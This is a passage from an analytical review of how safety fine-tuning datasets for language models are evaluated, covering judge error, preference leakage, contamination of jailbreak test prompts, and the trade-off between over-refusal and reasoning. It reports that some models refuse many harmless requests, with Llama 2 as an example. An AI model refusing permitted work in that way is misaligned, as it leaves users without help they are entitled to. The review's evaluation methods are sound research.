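The largest STAR-1 model gained most of its lead on WildJailbreak, where its observed unsafe rate was 6.4%, compared with 30.4% for the instruct model. Llama Guard's published error rates allow a rough check of these figures.

If the judge flagged too many of the instruct model's answers, with Llama Guard 3's error rates on stories ($s = 0.98$, $c = 0.82$), that model's true rate would be 15.5%. The judge may also have missed some of the STAR-1 model's harmful answers. *Style Over Substance* found that Llama Guard 4 caught about 81% of harmful answers with the most effective sentence in place. With that $s$ and no false alarms, the STAR-1 model's true rate would be 7.9%. Under both assumptions, the lead on this benchmark would fall from 24.0 points to 7.6, and the average lead over the four benchmarks from 8.1 to about 4.0 (own calculations).

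So judge error could have greatly inflated the result, but it doesn't disappear even under these pessimistic assumptions. False alarms alone would explain the whole WildJailbreak gap only if Llama Guard had flagged about 26% of the instruct model's safe answers and none of the STAR-1 model's (own calculation, assuming it caught all the unsafe ones). That rate is higher than the 12% to 18% in *Know Thy Judge*, though the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* did worse than that on borderline answers.

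Smaller leads are easier to overturn. LIS's lead of 2.9 F1 points over the full WildJailbreak dataset on Llama would disappear if the judge had counted 32.1% of the LIS model's responses to harmless prompts as refusals instead of 27.7% (own calculation). A different judge could easily produce that 4.4-point difference, because LIS teaches a model to give partial refusals, which one judge may count as refusals and another may not.

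### When the judge is related to the data

A judge may also favour a model because its training data came from a model made by the same company as the judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a judge can be related to the model that wrote the data. They can be the same model, one can descend from the other (by further training or by training on its outputs), or they can belong to the same family, as different versions of GPT do.

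For the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained copies of two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers and called the resulting models students. The three large models then judged pairs of students on two general conversation benchmarks with 500 and 805 questions.

If $W_{ij}$ is the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, and $A_i$ is the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, the preference leakage score is

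$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_i}{A_i} + \frac{W_{jj}-A_j}{A_j}\right)$$

The score measures how far each judge rates its own student above the two judges' average, as a percentage of that average. A score of zero means no favouritism. If the average win rate is 50%, a score of 23.6% means that a student wins about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and 38% when the other model is (own calculation).

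| Judge's relation to the model that wrote the data | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer descended from the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Writer descended from the judge, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These scores are for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, or of models descended from them. Between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was close to zero (−0.1% for the Mistral students and 1.7% for the Qwen students), but every pair that included Gemini scored at least 16%. Part of the effect may therefore come from Gemini judging answers differently from the other two.

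The bias seems to come through style. The judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained for the task identified the right student 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The score also varied with the training method, from 23.6% for supervised fine-tuning, which most small safety datasets use, to 5.2% for DPO.

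A model that rates its own students highly may be rating them accurately. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) criticises earlier measures of self-preference for this reason and instead compares a judge's scores with separate reference judgements. The leakage score partly avoids this problem because both judges rate the same answers, but it can't show which judge is right.

### Does this carry over to safety labels?

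*Preference Leakage*, by Li, Sun and colleagues, tested which of two helpful answers a judge prefers, and found the smallest bias on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. A safety label leaves less room for taste than a preference does, because it is a yes-or-no decision about one answer under a policy. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared models on medical questions and found that the ones people preferred did not consistently have the fewest safety failures.

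Direct tests on safety labels have so far found little sign that judges favour models from their own families. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, checked whether its three judges reported lower failure rates for these models and found no strong pattern. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite labelled mental-health conversations as harmful or not. They agreed about as often on a GPT model's answers (60%) as on a Gemini model's (62%). But across eight models they agreed only 41% to 62% of the time, which makes a modest bias hard to detect.

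Other results leave the question open. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models from their own families, while Llama 3 8B gave its own answers lower scores. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites a study that found same-family preference even when judges scored answers against a written rubric, which is closer to safety labelling than freely choosing between two answers. None of these papers repeated the leakage experiment with safety data. To do that, researchers would have two models write refusals to the same harmful requests, train a student on each set, and have both models and a group of people label the students' answers.

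STAR-1 partly avoids this problem. DeepSeek-R1 generated its training answers and GPT-4o selected them, but Llama Guard, which did neither, judged the trained models. Wang and colleagues chose Llama Guard because earlier work had found it more accurate than phrase matching, OpenAI's moderation tool and HarmBench's classifier. If GPT-4o had also been the judge, it would have scored models trained to imitate answers it had already rated 10 out of 10.

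The defence is incomplete because GPT-4o and Llama Guard may miss the same problems. Keeping only answers that one model rates perfectly safe could favour wording that other judges also readily rate as safe. Both the training policies and the judge also draw on Meta's rules.

### Do juries and audits solve the problem?

A jury combines the verdicts of several judges, usually by majority vote. If three judges each miss 20% of unsafe answers independently, the majority vote misses only 10.4% (own calculation). The gain disappears if all three miss the same answers.

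Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried three juries. The best had three members, chosen partly because their biases ran in opposite directions, and was much less sensitive to wording than most single judges. It still reacted to apologies and to the order of the answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* is less encouraging, because it found that judges' mistakes were far from independent. On answers that three of its judges all got wrong, the fourth judge's accuracy fell to as low as 17%, and near-unanimous verdicts were sometimes wrong.

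Some judges agree well with people. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard matched the human labels on 92% and 93% of the original answers in *Know Thy Judge*. A researcher can reasonably trust such a judge to rank two models that score 20 points apart and answer in a similar style. But high agreement on one collection of answers doesn't guarantee robustness. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that the judges closest to human opinion were not always the least sensitive to wording. For example, if most safe answers in a labelled collection begin with an apology, a judge that only detects apologies will score well on it.

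Auditing the judge on the answers it will score is more reliable. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding their fixed sentences to those answers and reporting how many verdicts change. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend publishing the judge's error rates separately for each model, and Fiedler adds that those rates should be reported with intervals. The low figures for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and for the content-only instructions suggest that a careful researcher can find a judge whose verdicts hardly depend on wording.

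For the most important comparisons, people could label the answers themselves. Two models' answers to the 250 WildJailbreak prompts make 500 texts, which would take one reader about 17 hours at two minutes each (own calculation). If a second reader checked for mistakes and the models' names were hidden from both readers, WildJailbreak, the test behind three quarters of STAR-1's lead, would no longer need an automated judge.

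## Are the test prompts too close to the training data?

A model may refuse harmful test prompts because it has learned to recognise harmful requests in general, or only because the test prompts resemble its training prompts. The safety rate looks the same either way, but only general recognition helps when a user words a request differently from the training prompts.

### Four degrees of closeness

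| Closeness | Example | What a good score may reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Identical items | A test prompt also appears in the training set, word for word | Memory of that prompt |
| Paraphrases | Training: "How do I break into a house?" Test: "What is the easiest way into a locked home?" | Familiarity with that request in any wording |
| Shared ancestor | Both sets took prompts from the same older collection | Memory of prompts that both sets kept, and familiarity with the collection's topics and phrasing |
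| Same process, new items | The same people or program wrote both sets, with no prompt in common | Familiarity with the writers' habits |

A test prompt is contaminated if the training data contains the same prompt or a close paraphrase of it. A test whose prompts come from the same source or process as the training data is called in-distribution. Researchers often run in-distribution tests on purpose, and these tests may contain no contaminated prompts.

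The difference between contamination and an in-distribution test probably matters less for safety than for mathematics. A leaked mathematics question lets a model memorise one answer. The right response to a harmful request is nearly always some form of refusal, so a model gains little from memorising any single prompt. It gains more from learning a cue that marks the type of prompt, such as a stock opening or a recurring kind of role-play, and every prompt generated by the same process may share that cue.

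An experiment with reasoning and programming tests supports part of this. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve a test item, however different the wording. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points both on those items and on the other half, which had no duplicates in the training data. Exact copies and reworded versions had similar effects, while texts on similar topics that were not duplicates had almost none.

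Accuracy did not rise on a related benchmark, so the model seems to have improved at MuSR rather than at reasoning in general. This evidence is weak, though, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on that benchmark. Even when duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, roughly their natural rate in Olmo's data, accuracy on the unseen MuSR items rose by 10 to 11 points. MuSR questions have definite answers, so refusals may behave differently. But the result suggests that deleting leaked prompts from a test may not be enough, because the benefit can spread to the remaining prompts.

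### New questions from the same writers

*AnswerCarefully* is a clear example of in-distribution testing. Hired annotators wrote 1,800 Japanese questions with reference answers, covering 56 specific harms. The researchers trained on 1,464 of these questions and tested on the other 336, six for each harm. The share of test answers with a safety violation fell from 44.5% to 27.4%, and to 15.3% when the researchers copied the safety examples sixteen times.

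The only other test in *AnswerCarefully*'s training experiment measured general usefulness. The results therefore show that the model learned what the dataset teaches, but not how it handles dangerous questions from another source. Those lessons may still be much of what a Japanese developer wants, since 27% of the dataset's questions contain culture-specific content that a translated English test would probably lack.

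The model trained on the second version of the dataset did better than the one trained on the first (27.4% against 35.7%, where lower is better), but this is hard to interpret because the second version had nearly twice as many training questions and also supplied the test questions. Using GPT-4 as the judge may have added to the advantage. Its ratings correlated better with human ratings when it was given the annotators' reference answers (0.67 against 0.51). If it was also given them in the training experiment, it was comparing the model's answers with ones written by the people who wrote the model's training answers.

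### LIS on its own prompts and on other people's

Li and colleagues tested LIS, their set of 2,400 examples, on both kinds of prompt. To choose its mix of harmful and harmless examples, they set aside 2,000 harmful prompts from TRIDENT-Edge. They also took 500 harmless prompts from OR-Bench and had the same group of models that wrote the harmless half of LIS rewrite them. None of these validation prompts overlapped with the training set. The table compares Llama 3.1 8B's results on these prompts with its results on the outside benchmarks in the main experiment.

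| Test prompts | Unsafe rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| From LIS's own pipeline | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Outside benchmarks, average | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| Outside benchmarks, range | 0.0% to 12.5% | 10.5% to 51.9% |

Closeness does not explain the whole gap, because the two experiments also used different training settings and safety judges. The validation runs used a learning rate ten times lower and 8 examples per weight update instead of 32. Qwen3Guard, which Li and colleagues had also used to screen prompts when building LIS, labelled the validation answers. In the main experiment, the benchmarks' own classifiers or Llama Guard labelled the answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged over-refusal in both experiments, but it followed each benchmark's own protocol for the outside tests.

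The outside prompts also seem to be harder. A model trained only on 1,200 harmful requests refused 12.0% of the harmless validation prompts, while one trained on 2,400 harmful requests refused 56.5% of the outside ones. When half the training examples were harmless, the rates were 1.4% and 27.7%. Adding harmless examples therefore removed about 88% of the refusals on prompts from the same pipeline as the training data and 51% on the outside prompts (own calculation). This comparison is rough because the training sets and settings differed, but it separates the difficulty of the prompts from the benefit of familiarity better than the raw rates do.

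Li and colleagues were right to use the validation scores to design the dataset and to base their main claim on the outside benchmarks. If they had reported only the validation scores, LIS would have appeared to solve over-refusal almost completely.

### When a test helps to shape the dataset

FalseReject, one of the five over-refusal tests, is not entirely independent of LIS. It inspired both the rewriting method and the instructions that Li and colleagues gave the models doing the rewriting.

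On Llama, the LIS model refused 10.5% of the FalseReject prompts, its lowest rate on the five tests, and an average of 32.0% on the other four. The model trained on all of WildJailbreak did the opposite, refusing 48.7% on FalseReject and an average of 23.5% on the others. The table shows how much the F1 scores depend on the choice of tests. The averages and the table rows with fewer tests are this report's own calculations.

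| Starting model and tests | LIS | WildJailbreak, all 262,000 | WildJailbreak, random 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all tests | 82.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Llama, without FalseReject | 79.5 | 82.4 | 73.9 |
| Llama, also without the tuning benchmarks | 81.4 | 81.8 | 72.8 |
| Qwen, all tests | 87.1 | 79.7 | 76.6 |
| Qwen, without FalseReject | 86.1 | 83.8 | 79.9 |
| Qwen, also without the tuning benchmarks | 89.5 | 83.6 | 78.8 |

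Without FalseReject, the full WildJailbreak dataset overtakes LIS on Llama. On Qwen, LIS stays ahead, but its lead falls from 7.4 points to 2.3. The best evidence that LIS has better examples was its lead over the random WildJailbreak sample, and that lead shrinks from about 11 points to about 6 on both models.

Dropping a test can change a ranking, so the reason for dropping it must not depend on the result. Leaving out XSTest instead of FalseReject would increase LIS's lead on Llama from 2.9 points to 7.6 (own calculation). FalseReject is the only over-refusal test whose removal reverses the order on Llama, and it is also the only one known to have influenced LIS's design.

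This influence doesn't prove leakage. The seed prompts for the harmless half came from OR-Bench, and nothing in the published method suggests that FalseReject's test prompts entered the training data. But a model trained on data that borrows a benchmark's idea of a difficult harmless request should do well on that benchmark. FalseReject's scoring may also favor LIS, which teaches partial refusals. In one example that Li and colleagues publish, the judge labels such an answer "Safe Partial Compliance" and counts it as correct.

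The LIS model also picked up more superficial habits from its training answers. In the harmless half of the training data, 65.2% of answers end with a hope that the reply helps. The model ended 20.0% of its safe answers to disguised harmful requests the same way, while models trained on TRIDENT-Edge or on LIS's harmful requests alone never did. A benchmark or judge that rewards this style would favour LIS for reasons unrelated to safety.

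Three other benchmarks had a smaller role. Li and colleagues scored 108 combinations of training settings on SALAD-Bench and S-Eval, and 60 of them also on XSTest. They later used all three benchmarks as tests, so none is strictly held out. The settings from this search were used to choose the mix for LIS and to compare selection methods. The main comparison used different settings, so the effect on the main results is indirect.

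Five benchmarks remain after excluding these three and FalseReject. On them, LIS and the full WildJailbreak dataset are practically level on Llama, and LIS leads by about 6 points on Qwen. Both models gave safe answers to more than 96% of the harmful prompts that remain, so these scores mostly reflect over-refusal. Matching a dataset a hundred times larger is still a good result for LIS, but a weaker one than beating that dataset on both models.

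### STAR-1 and its relatives

To build STAR-1, Wang and colleagues pooled prompts from 18 sources, including 300 from HarmBench and 100 from TDC, a red-teaming competition. Two of the other sources included prompts taken from AdvBench, an older set of harmful requests.

JBB-Behaviors, one of STAR-1's four tests, draws on the same collections. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) took 18 of the test's 100 harmful behaviours from AdvBench and 27 from TDC and HarmBench, and wrote the other 55 themselves. So up to 45 of the 100 test prompts could have been in STAR-1's raw pool.

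To check for this problem, Wang and colleagues also ran their three duplicate filters against "the test set", according to their appendix. They removed training prompts that shared eight consecutive words with a test prompt, or whose similarity to one was above 0.6 in vocabulary or above 0.7 in embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning).

STAR-1 doesn't name the tests it compared against, but it presumably means the four safety benchmarks. Shared sources alone are therefore no reason to accuse it of contamination.

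Even if all 45 borrowed prompts had leaked into the training data, memory of them could not account for the published scores on JBB-Behaviors. The largest STAR-1 model gave 99 safe answers out of 100, so it must have answered at least 54 of the 55 original prompts safely. The smallest gave 96, so it must have answered at least 51 of the 55 safely, or 93% (own calculation). Before training on STAR-1, that model had answered only 19 of all 100 prompts safely.

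WildJailbreak is a more serious concern. It supplied about 49% of the raw prompts for STAR-1 (own calculation), and as a test it accounts for three quarters of the largest model's lead over its instruct counterpart. Training and test prompts can be kept separate, since WildJailbreak has an evaluation subset, which *DiffuGuard* (2025) used for its own tests. Wang and colleagues say only that they picked 250 jailbreak prompts at random. If they took them from the training subset, their filter should still have removed close matches.

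But filtering out similar prompts does not make the test independent. WildJailbreak's disguised requests all come from one process, which adds two to seven tricks to each plain request. Training on STAR-1 may have exposed the model to many of these tricks, and the test would then measure how well the model handles new combinations of them. Wang and colleagues describe WildJailbreak as having harder "OOD" (out-of-distribution) scenarios, but they also list it among their sources, which is difficult to reconcile with that description.

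This objection applies less to a comparison within STAR-1's own pool. The 7-billion-parameter model gave safe answers to 74.0% of the WildJailbreak prompts after training on 1,000 medium-scoring examples from the pool, and to 87.6% after training on STAR-1. Both sets come from the same sources, so familiarity is less likely to explain that gap, though the share of WildJailbreak prompts in each set may differ. Researchers could find out how much familiarity contributed to the lead over the instruct models by replacing the WildJailbreak prompts in STAR-1 with prompts from other sources and training again.

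### What do the checks miss?

Searching for shared words finds copies but misses most paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues applied filters from several model developers to semantic duplicates they had found in Olmo's training data. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the duplicates of CodeForces, a set of programming problems. All the filters together removed 10.9% of them, and 0.6% of the duplicates of a second programming benchmark.

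Embedding similarity catches more paraphrases, but it requires a cut-off. In the same study, 60% to 85% of pairs with a similarity score above 0.8 were real duplicates. A low cut-off throws away useful training examples, while a high one lets duplicates through. Safety prompts make the choice harder. An embedding model can give similar embeddings to prompts about killing a person and killing a Python process, although the right answers are opposites. A harmful request inside a long story may have a low similarity score with the same request asked plainly.

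Researchers can also have a language model check each suspicious pair, as Spiesberger and colleagues did. The model recognised at least 96% of the pairs that they considered equivalent, but it missed 30% of one looser type of duplicate. For a dataset with only 1,000 examples, people could check the closest matches themselves.

Rescoring a model on only the original prompts avoids the cut-off. JBB-Behaviors lists the source of every prompt, so anyone with a model's answers can score the 55 original ones separately. But 55 prompts make a small test, and they may be easier or harder than the borrowed ones. Rescoring also misses any benefit that spreads from copied prompts to new ones, as happened with MuSR.

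None of these methods detects that two sets of different prompts came from the same process, so readers depend on what the researchers disclose. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026), which trained on 250 AdvBench requests and tested on HarmBench, is a good example of such disclosure. It reports no duplicated prompts, even after ignoring differences in formatting, but it does report related intents and states that it does not claim the two sets are fully independent.

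### What has the base model already read?

A model may also have seen the test prompts before anyone fine-tuned it for safety. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, added safety text to the last part of a small model's pretraining and then looked for their test prompts in it. They found 196 of 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, 185 of them word for word, but only 2 of 520 from AdvBench and 3 of 200 from the harmful part of XSTest.

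They removed the overlapping prompts before reporting their main results. The safety text still helped the model keep its refusals during later training, and the benefit was largest on XSTest, which had little overlap to begin with, so contamination doesn't explain their finding. The overlap does show how unevenly a single training source can affect popular tests.

Developers can miss much larger overlaps. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test items from ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The developers had reported results on ZebraLogic and have since corrected the error. Outsiders could find the overlap because Olmo's training data, unlike Qwen's or Llama's, is public.

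Where the data is secret, researchers have to look for indirect signs:

- They can write a new test in the style of an old one and see whether scores fall. *EvalSafetyGap* describes how this worked for a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some Phi and Mistral models did clearly worse on the new questions, while some frontier models scored about the same.
- They can hide part of a test item that the model couldn't work out from the rest and ask the model to fill it in. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed correctly much more often on existing public benchmarks than on newly generated questions.

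Both examples come from tests of ability. Scores may also fall because the new questions are harder, and a model that fails to fill in the gap may still have learned something from the item.

Contamination of the base model affects some comparisons more than others. When researchers train the same starting model on LIS and on WildJailbreak, both versions have the same pretraining data, so they largely share any advantage from it. STAR-1 and the instruct models are less likely to share such an advantage equally, because their later training differed. It is also unclear whether contamination would raise or lower a safety score, since a model pretrained on many harmful questions alongside harmful answers might be more likely to comply.

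### Hidden and renewable tests

Most safety prompts are public, so they can easily end up in training data. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviewed 13 public collections that researchers use to test whether models refuse to write malicious code, including AdvBench and JailbreakBench. None of them restricted access to its prompts.

One alternative is to keep the test prompts secret. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, has one hidden set of prompts and one for practice. It covers 12 types of hazard, from violent crime to bad medical advice. Nobody can copy a hidden prompt into a training set by accident or look it up to raise a score, but developers can train on the practice prompts. If the hidden prompts come from the same process, the score is again in-distribution. Secrecy also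 makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a prompt is fair or a label is correct.

Another option is to keep replacing the prompts. Li and colleagues' tests included Jailbreak Distillation, a 2025 benchmark designed to be renewable. With Llama, the LIS models gave unsafe answers to 0.0% of its prompts, compared with 4.5% for the models trained on all of WildJailbreak. With Qwen, the rates were 2.6% and 3.9%. LIS has no known connection to this benchmark, so these low rates are better evidence than those on its own validation prompts.

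Writing new test prompts after the training data is complete rules out word-for-word copies. But if a developer trains a model on output from the program that generates the test, new prompts from that program will still resemble the training data.

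## Is the better score bought with refusals and lost ability?

A model that refuses every request has an unsafe rate of zero, and safety fine-tuning can make a model refuse more often. It can also make the model worse at mathematics and other reasoning, which a safety test doesn't measure. A lower unsafe rate is therefore weak evidence of a better model until researchers have also measured how often the model refuses harmless requests and how well it reasons.

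### Catching a model that refuses too much

XSTest remains a common test of over-refusal. Röttger and colleagues wrote 25 harmless questions for each of ten types, each resembling harmful requests in a different way. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), some mention violence in a video game, and others ask about definitions or historical events.

In 2023, the largest Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt, fully complied with none of the harmful prompts. But it fully refused 38% of the harmless ones and partly refused another 21.6%. Röttger and colleagues suggest that such models react to words like "kill" regardless of the rest of the sentence.

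XSTest can show that a model refuses harmless prompts, but its creators point out that a good score is weak evidence that the model doesn't have this problem, because the test's prompts are all short English questions. Later tests use other kinds of prompt and can give very different results. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models, most of them from 2024 or earlier. Airavata-7B refused 1.6% of the harmless prompts on XSTest but 40.7% on OR-Bench, while Teuken-7B refused 11.1% on XSTest and 4.6% on OR-Bench.

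For LIS, too, the choice of test determines which dataset looks clearly better. On Llama, the LIS model refused 34.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts and the model trained on all of WildJailbreak refused 6.4%, but the LIS model did far better than the WildJailbreak model on FalseReject.

Judges seem to agree more about refusals than about harmful answers. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges from different model families. Their over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.990, but for harmful answers the correlation was only 0.356. A paper's over-refusal rate may therefore be more reliable than its unsafe rate.

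### What fewer refusals cost STAR-1

Wang and colleagues noticed signs of over-refusal in the models they trained on STAR-1. To reduce it, they had GPT-4o turn each of the 1,000 harmful requests into a harmless one with a similar structure. For example, "How to break into a house?" became "How to break into a locked Excel spreadsheet?" DeepSeek-R1 answered the new requests, and GPT-4o kept the 915 examples that it gave full marks for safety, reasoning and willingness to answer.

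With these 915 examples added, two models answered an average of 78.1% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 68.9%. Their average safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. Wang and colleagues call this a modest compromise, but the unsafe rate rose by more than half, from 6.0% to 9.7% (own calculation).

The safety and reasoning averages match those of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. If those were the two models, their lead over the corresponding instruct models shrank from about 11 points to about 7 (own calculation). So over-refusal explains at most part of STAR-1's lead, unless the instruct models also refuse far fewer harmless requests. The main comparison uses only harmful prompts, so it can't show whether they do.

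The improvement might also be smaller on other tests. The spreadsheet example closely resembles XSTest's question about killing a Python process, and the instructions for filtering the new examples use XSTest's definitions of full and partial refusal.

However, the trade-off between over-refusal and unsafe responses varies. In the validation runs by Li and colleagues, the harmless half of LIS removed most of the over-refusal and raised the unsafe rate only from 0.85% to 1.1%, although the increase may be larger on prompts less like the training data.

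### Partial answers and safe alternatives

Wang and colleagues gave a full answer one point and a partial refusal half a point, so the 68.9% may overstate the share of prompts answered in full. The models could have fully answered as few as 37.8% of the prompts and partly refused the rest (own calculation).

Automated judges are also unreliable at recognising partial refusals. Röttger and colleagues hand-labelled 21.6% of the answers from Llama 2 with its system prompt as partial refusals, while GPT-4 labelled 5.6% that way. If each partial refusal earns half a point, the same answers score 51.2% with the hand labels and 66.8% with GPT-4's (own calculation). That difference is larger than the one the 915 examples made. Wang and colleagues used the newer GPT-4o, which may do better.

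Tests also differ in whether a partial answer counts as a failure. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) uses both FalseReject, which counts an answer as a success if it helps with the safe part of a request and declines the rest, and XSTest, which counts any partial refusal of a harmless prompt as an error.

Under both sets of definitions, an answer that only offers an alternative counts as a refusal. In XSTest's example, a user asks about smashing a piñata and is told they could decorate it instead. The label is fair for a harmless question like this. But if someone asks how to get into a neighbour's locked car because a child is inside, advice to call the emergency services is much more useful than a bare refusal, and a simple refusal count doesn't distinguish between them.

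*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) gives a more detailed scale, from 1 (a direct answer) to 5 (a refusal that also blocks safe related requests). Declining the exact request but offering a useful safe alternative scores 2, and a plain refusal scores 3. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) separates bare refusals, refusals with a reason, redirection, partial compliance and full compliance. It defines partial compliance as a deliberately vague or incomplete answer, but other papers use the term for different behaviour.

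The distinction matters more now that developers train for such answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method that rewards a model for being as helpful as it safely can, for example by giving a partial answer or a safe redirection. It reports that GPT-5, trained this way, was more helpful than the earlier o3, and safer on requests with both harmless and harmful uses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers the model towards adding an explanation and constructive alternatives to its refusal. On a simple refusal count, such a model could score no better than one trained on stock refusals.

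### How much reasoning does a model lose?

Wang and colleagues found that training on STAR-1 lowered their five models' reasoning accuracy by 1.1 points on average. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on the same dataset and found a loss of 17.1 points. The table shows accuracy before and after this training for s1.1-7B and the DeepSeek model of the same size, on the three tests both teams used.

| Test | DeepSeek 7B (Wang) | s1.1-7B (Xie) |
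|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 86.2% → 87.4% | 81.4% → 54.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 46.0% → 41.4% | 39.9% → 31.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (14 subjects) | 49.3% → 49.8% | 28.7% → 11.0% |
| Average of all the team's own tests | 60.4% → 57.4% | 57.8% → 40.7% |

The learning rate is an obvious possible cause. Both teams went through the data five times, but Xie and colleagues used a rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and Wang and colleagues used $1 \times 10^{-5}$, so each of Xie's updates could move the weights about five times as far.

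The starting model may matter too. The s1 project trained s1.1-7B to reason with about 1,000 examples, and a skill learned from so few may be easier to overwrite. The tests also differed. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for the reasoning and the answer together, which could cut off long reasoning. Even before safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, half the score of an ordinary Qwen instruct model (57.4%), so something in the set-up probably put it at a disadvantage.

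Training s1.1-7B at the lower rate and DeepSeek's model at the higher one would separate the first two causes. Until someone does both runs, neither 1.1 nor 17.1 points can be taken as the general figure for the loss STAR-1 causes.

The other two datasets reduced average accuracy more, from 57.8% to 18.5% with DirectRefusal and to 21.1% with R1-ACT. DirectRefusal's single fixed line of reasoning is a poor example of how to work through a mathematics problem. LIS seems to reduce accuracy much less, at least on an instruct model. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on it, average accuracy on four tests fell by 1.2 points, compared with 1.8 for TRIDENT-Edge (own calculation).

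### Rewriting the data in the model's own words

Xie and colleagues think the damage comes from training a model to imitate another model's writing. The model has to change more to produce text it would rarely have written itself, and that change may affect how it performs on other tasks.

To avoid this, they had s1.1-7B rewrite the reasoning and the answer from each training example separately, in its own words. Some rewrites ran past 5,000 tokens or included comments about the rewriting task. They caught these with a length limit and a list of phrases such as "let me rewrite", and used the original text instead. Then they trained the model on the result in the ordinary way.

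| Dataset | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, rewritten data | Safety rate, original data | Safety rate, rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

Rewriting recovered 77% of the lost accuracy with DirectRefusal and 58% with R1-ACT, but only 20% with STAR-1 (own calculation). But it also raised the unsafe rate with DirectRefusal from 0.5% to 3.7%. In a larger version of the experiment, with a 32-billion-parameter model, rewriting raised reasoning accuracy from 47.0% to 60.1% and lowered the safety rate from 97.0% to 93.9%.

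The explanation is less certain than the benefit. Xie and colleagues found that models whose answers to mathematics questions had drifted furthest from the original model's answers also reasoned worst. But a model that has lost its ability to reason will write different answers whatever caused the loss, so the correlation does little to support one explanation over another.

Training settings also matter. With rewritten DirectRefusal data, a learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-5}$ and QLoRA, a memory-saving version of LoRA, the model reached a safety rate of 98.7% and lost no reasoning accuracy (59.2%, against 57.8% before training). The matching run on the original data is hard to interpret because its scores on all three main safety tests were identical to the untrained model's, so the training apparently had no effect.

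One of these experiments supports the case for small datasets. As Xie and colleagues increased the number of unrewritten DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. Accuracy was 29.0% in a second experiment that apparently used the same 600 examples, so the exact size of the fall is doubtful. If each extra safety example reduces accuracy, developers have a good reason to use no more than necessary.

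### What does a combined score assume?

Li and colleagues rank datasets by F1, the harmonic mean of $1-U$ and $1-O$. The formula is symmetric, which makes it look neutral. But one point of each error rarely has the same effect on the score. The effect of a small change in $U$, relative to the same change in $O$, is

$$\frac{\partial F_1/\partial U}{\partial F_1/\partial O} = \left(\frac{1-O}{1-U}\right)^2$$

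This is 0.57 for the LIS model on Llama and 0.27 for the model trained on all of TRIDENT-Edge (own calculation). F1 therefore penalises an extra point of harmful answers less than an extra point of false refusals, and the more a model over-refuses, the less its harmful answers count. Few developers would choose that weighting. Röttger and colleagues say they don't regard the two problems as equivalent, and they think many applications can reasonably tolerate some over-refusal in exchange for much better safety.

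A linear cost puts the judgement in plain view:

$$C = wU + O$$

Here $w$ is the number of points of over-refusal that someone would accept to avoid one point of harmful answers. If LIS has the higher unsafe rate and a rival the higher over-refusal rate, the two cost the same when

$$w = \frac{O_{\text{rival}} - O_{\text{LIS}}}{U_{\text{LIS}} - U_{\text{rival}}}$$

Above that weight, the rival is better. The table gives the break-even weights, calculated for this report from the published rates.

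| Rival to LIS | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge, all 19,000 | 8.9 | 3.5 |
| TRIDENT-Core, all 26,000 | 12.3 | 3.7 |
| WildJailbreak, all 262,000 | LIS better at any weight | LIS better at any weight |

On Llama, TRIDENT-Edge does better than LIS once a harmful answer counts about nine times as much as a false refusal, and on Qwen once it counts three and a half times as much.

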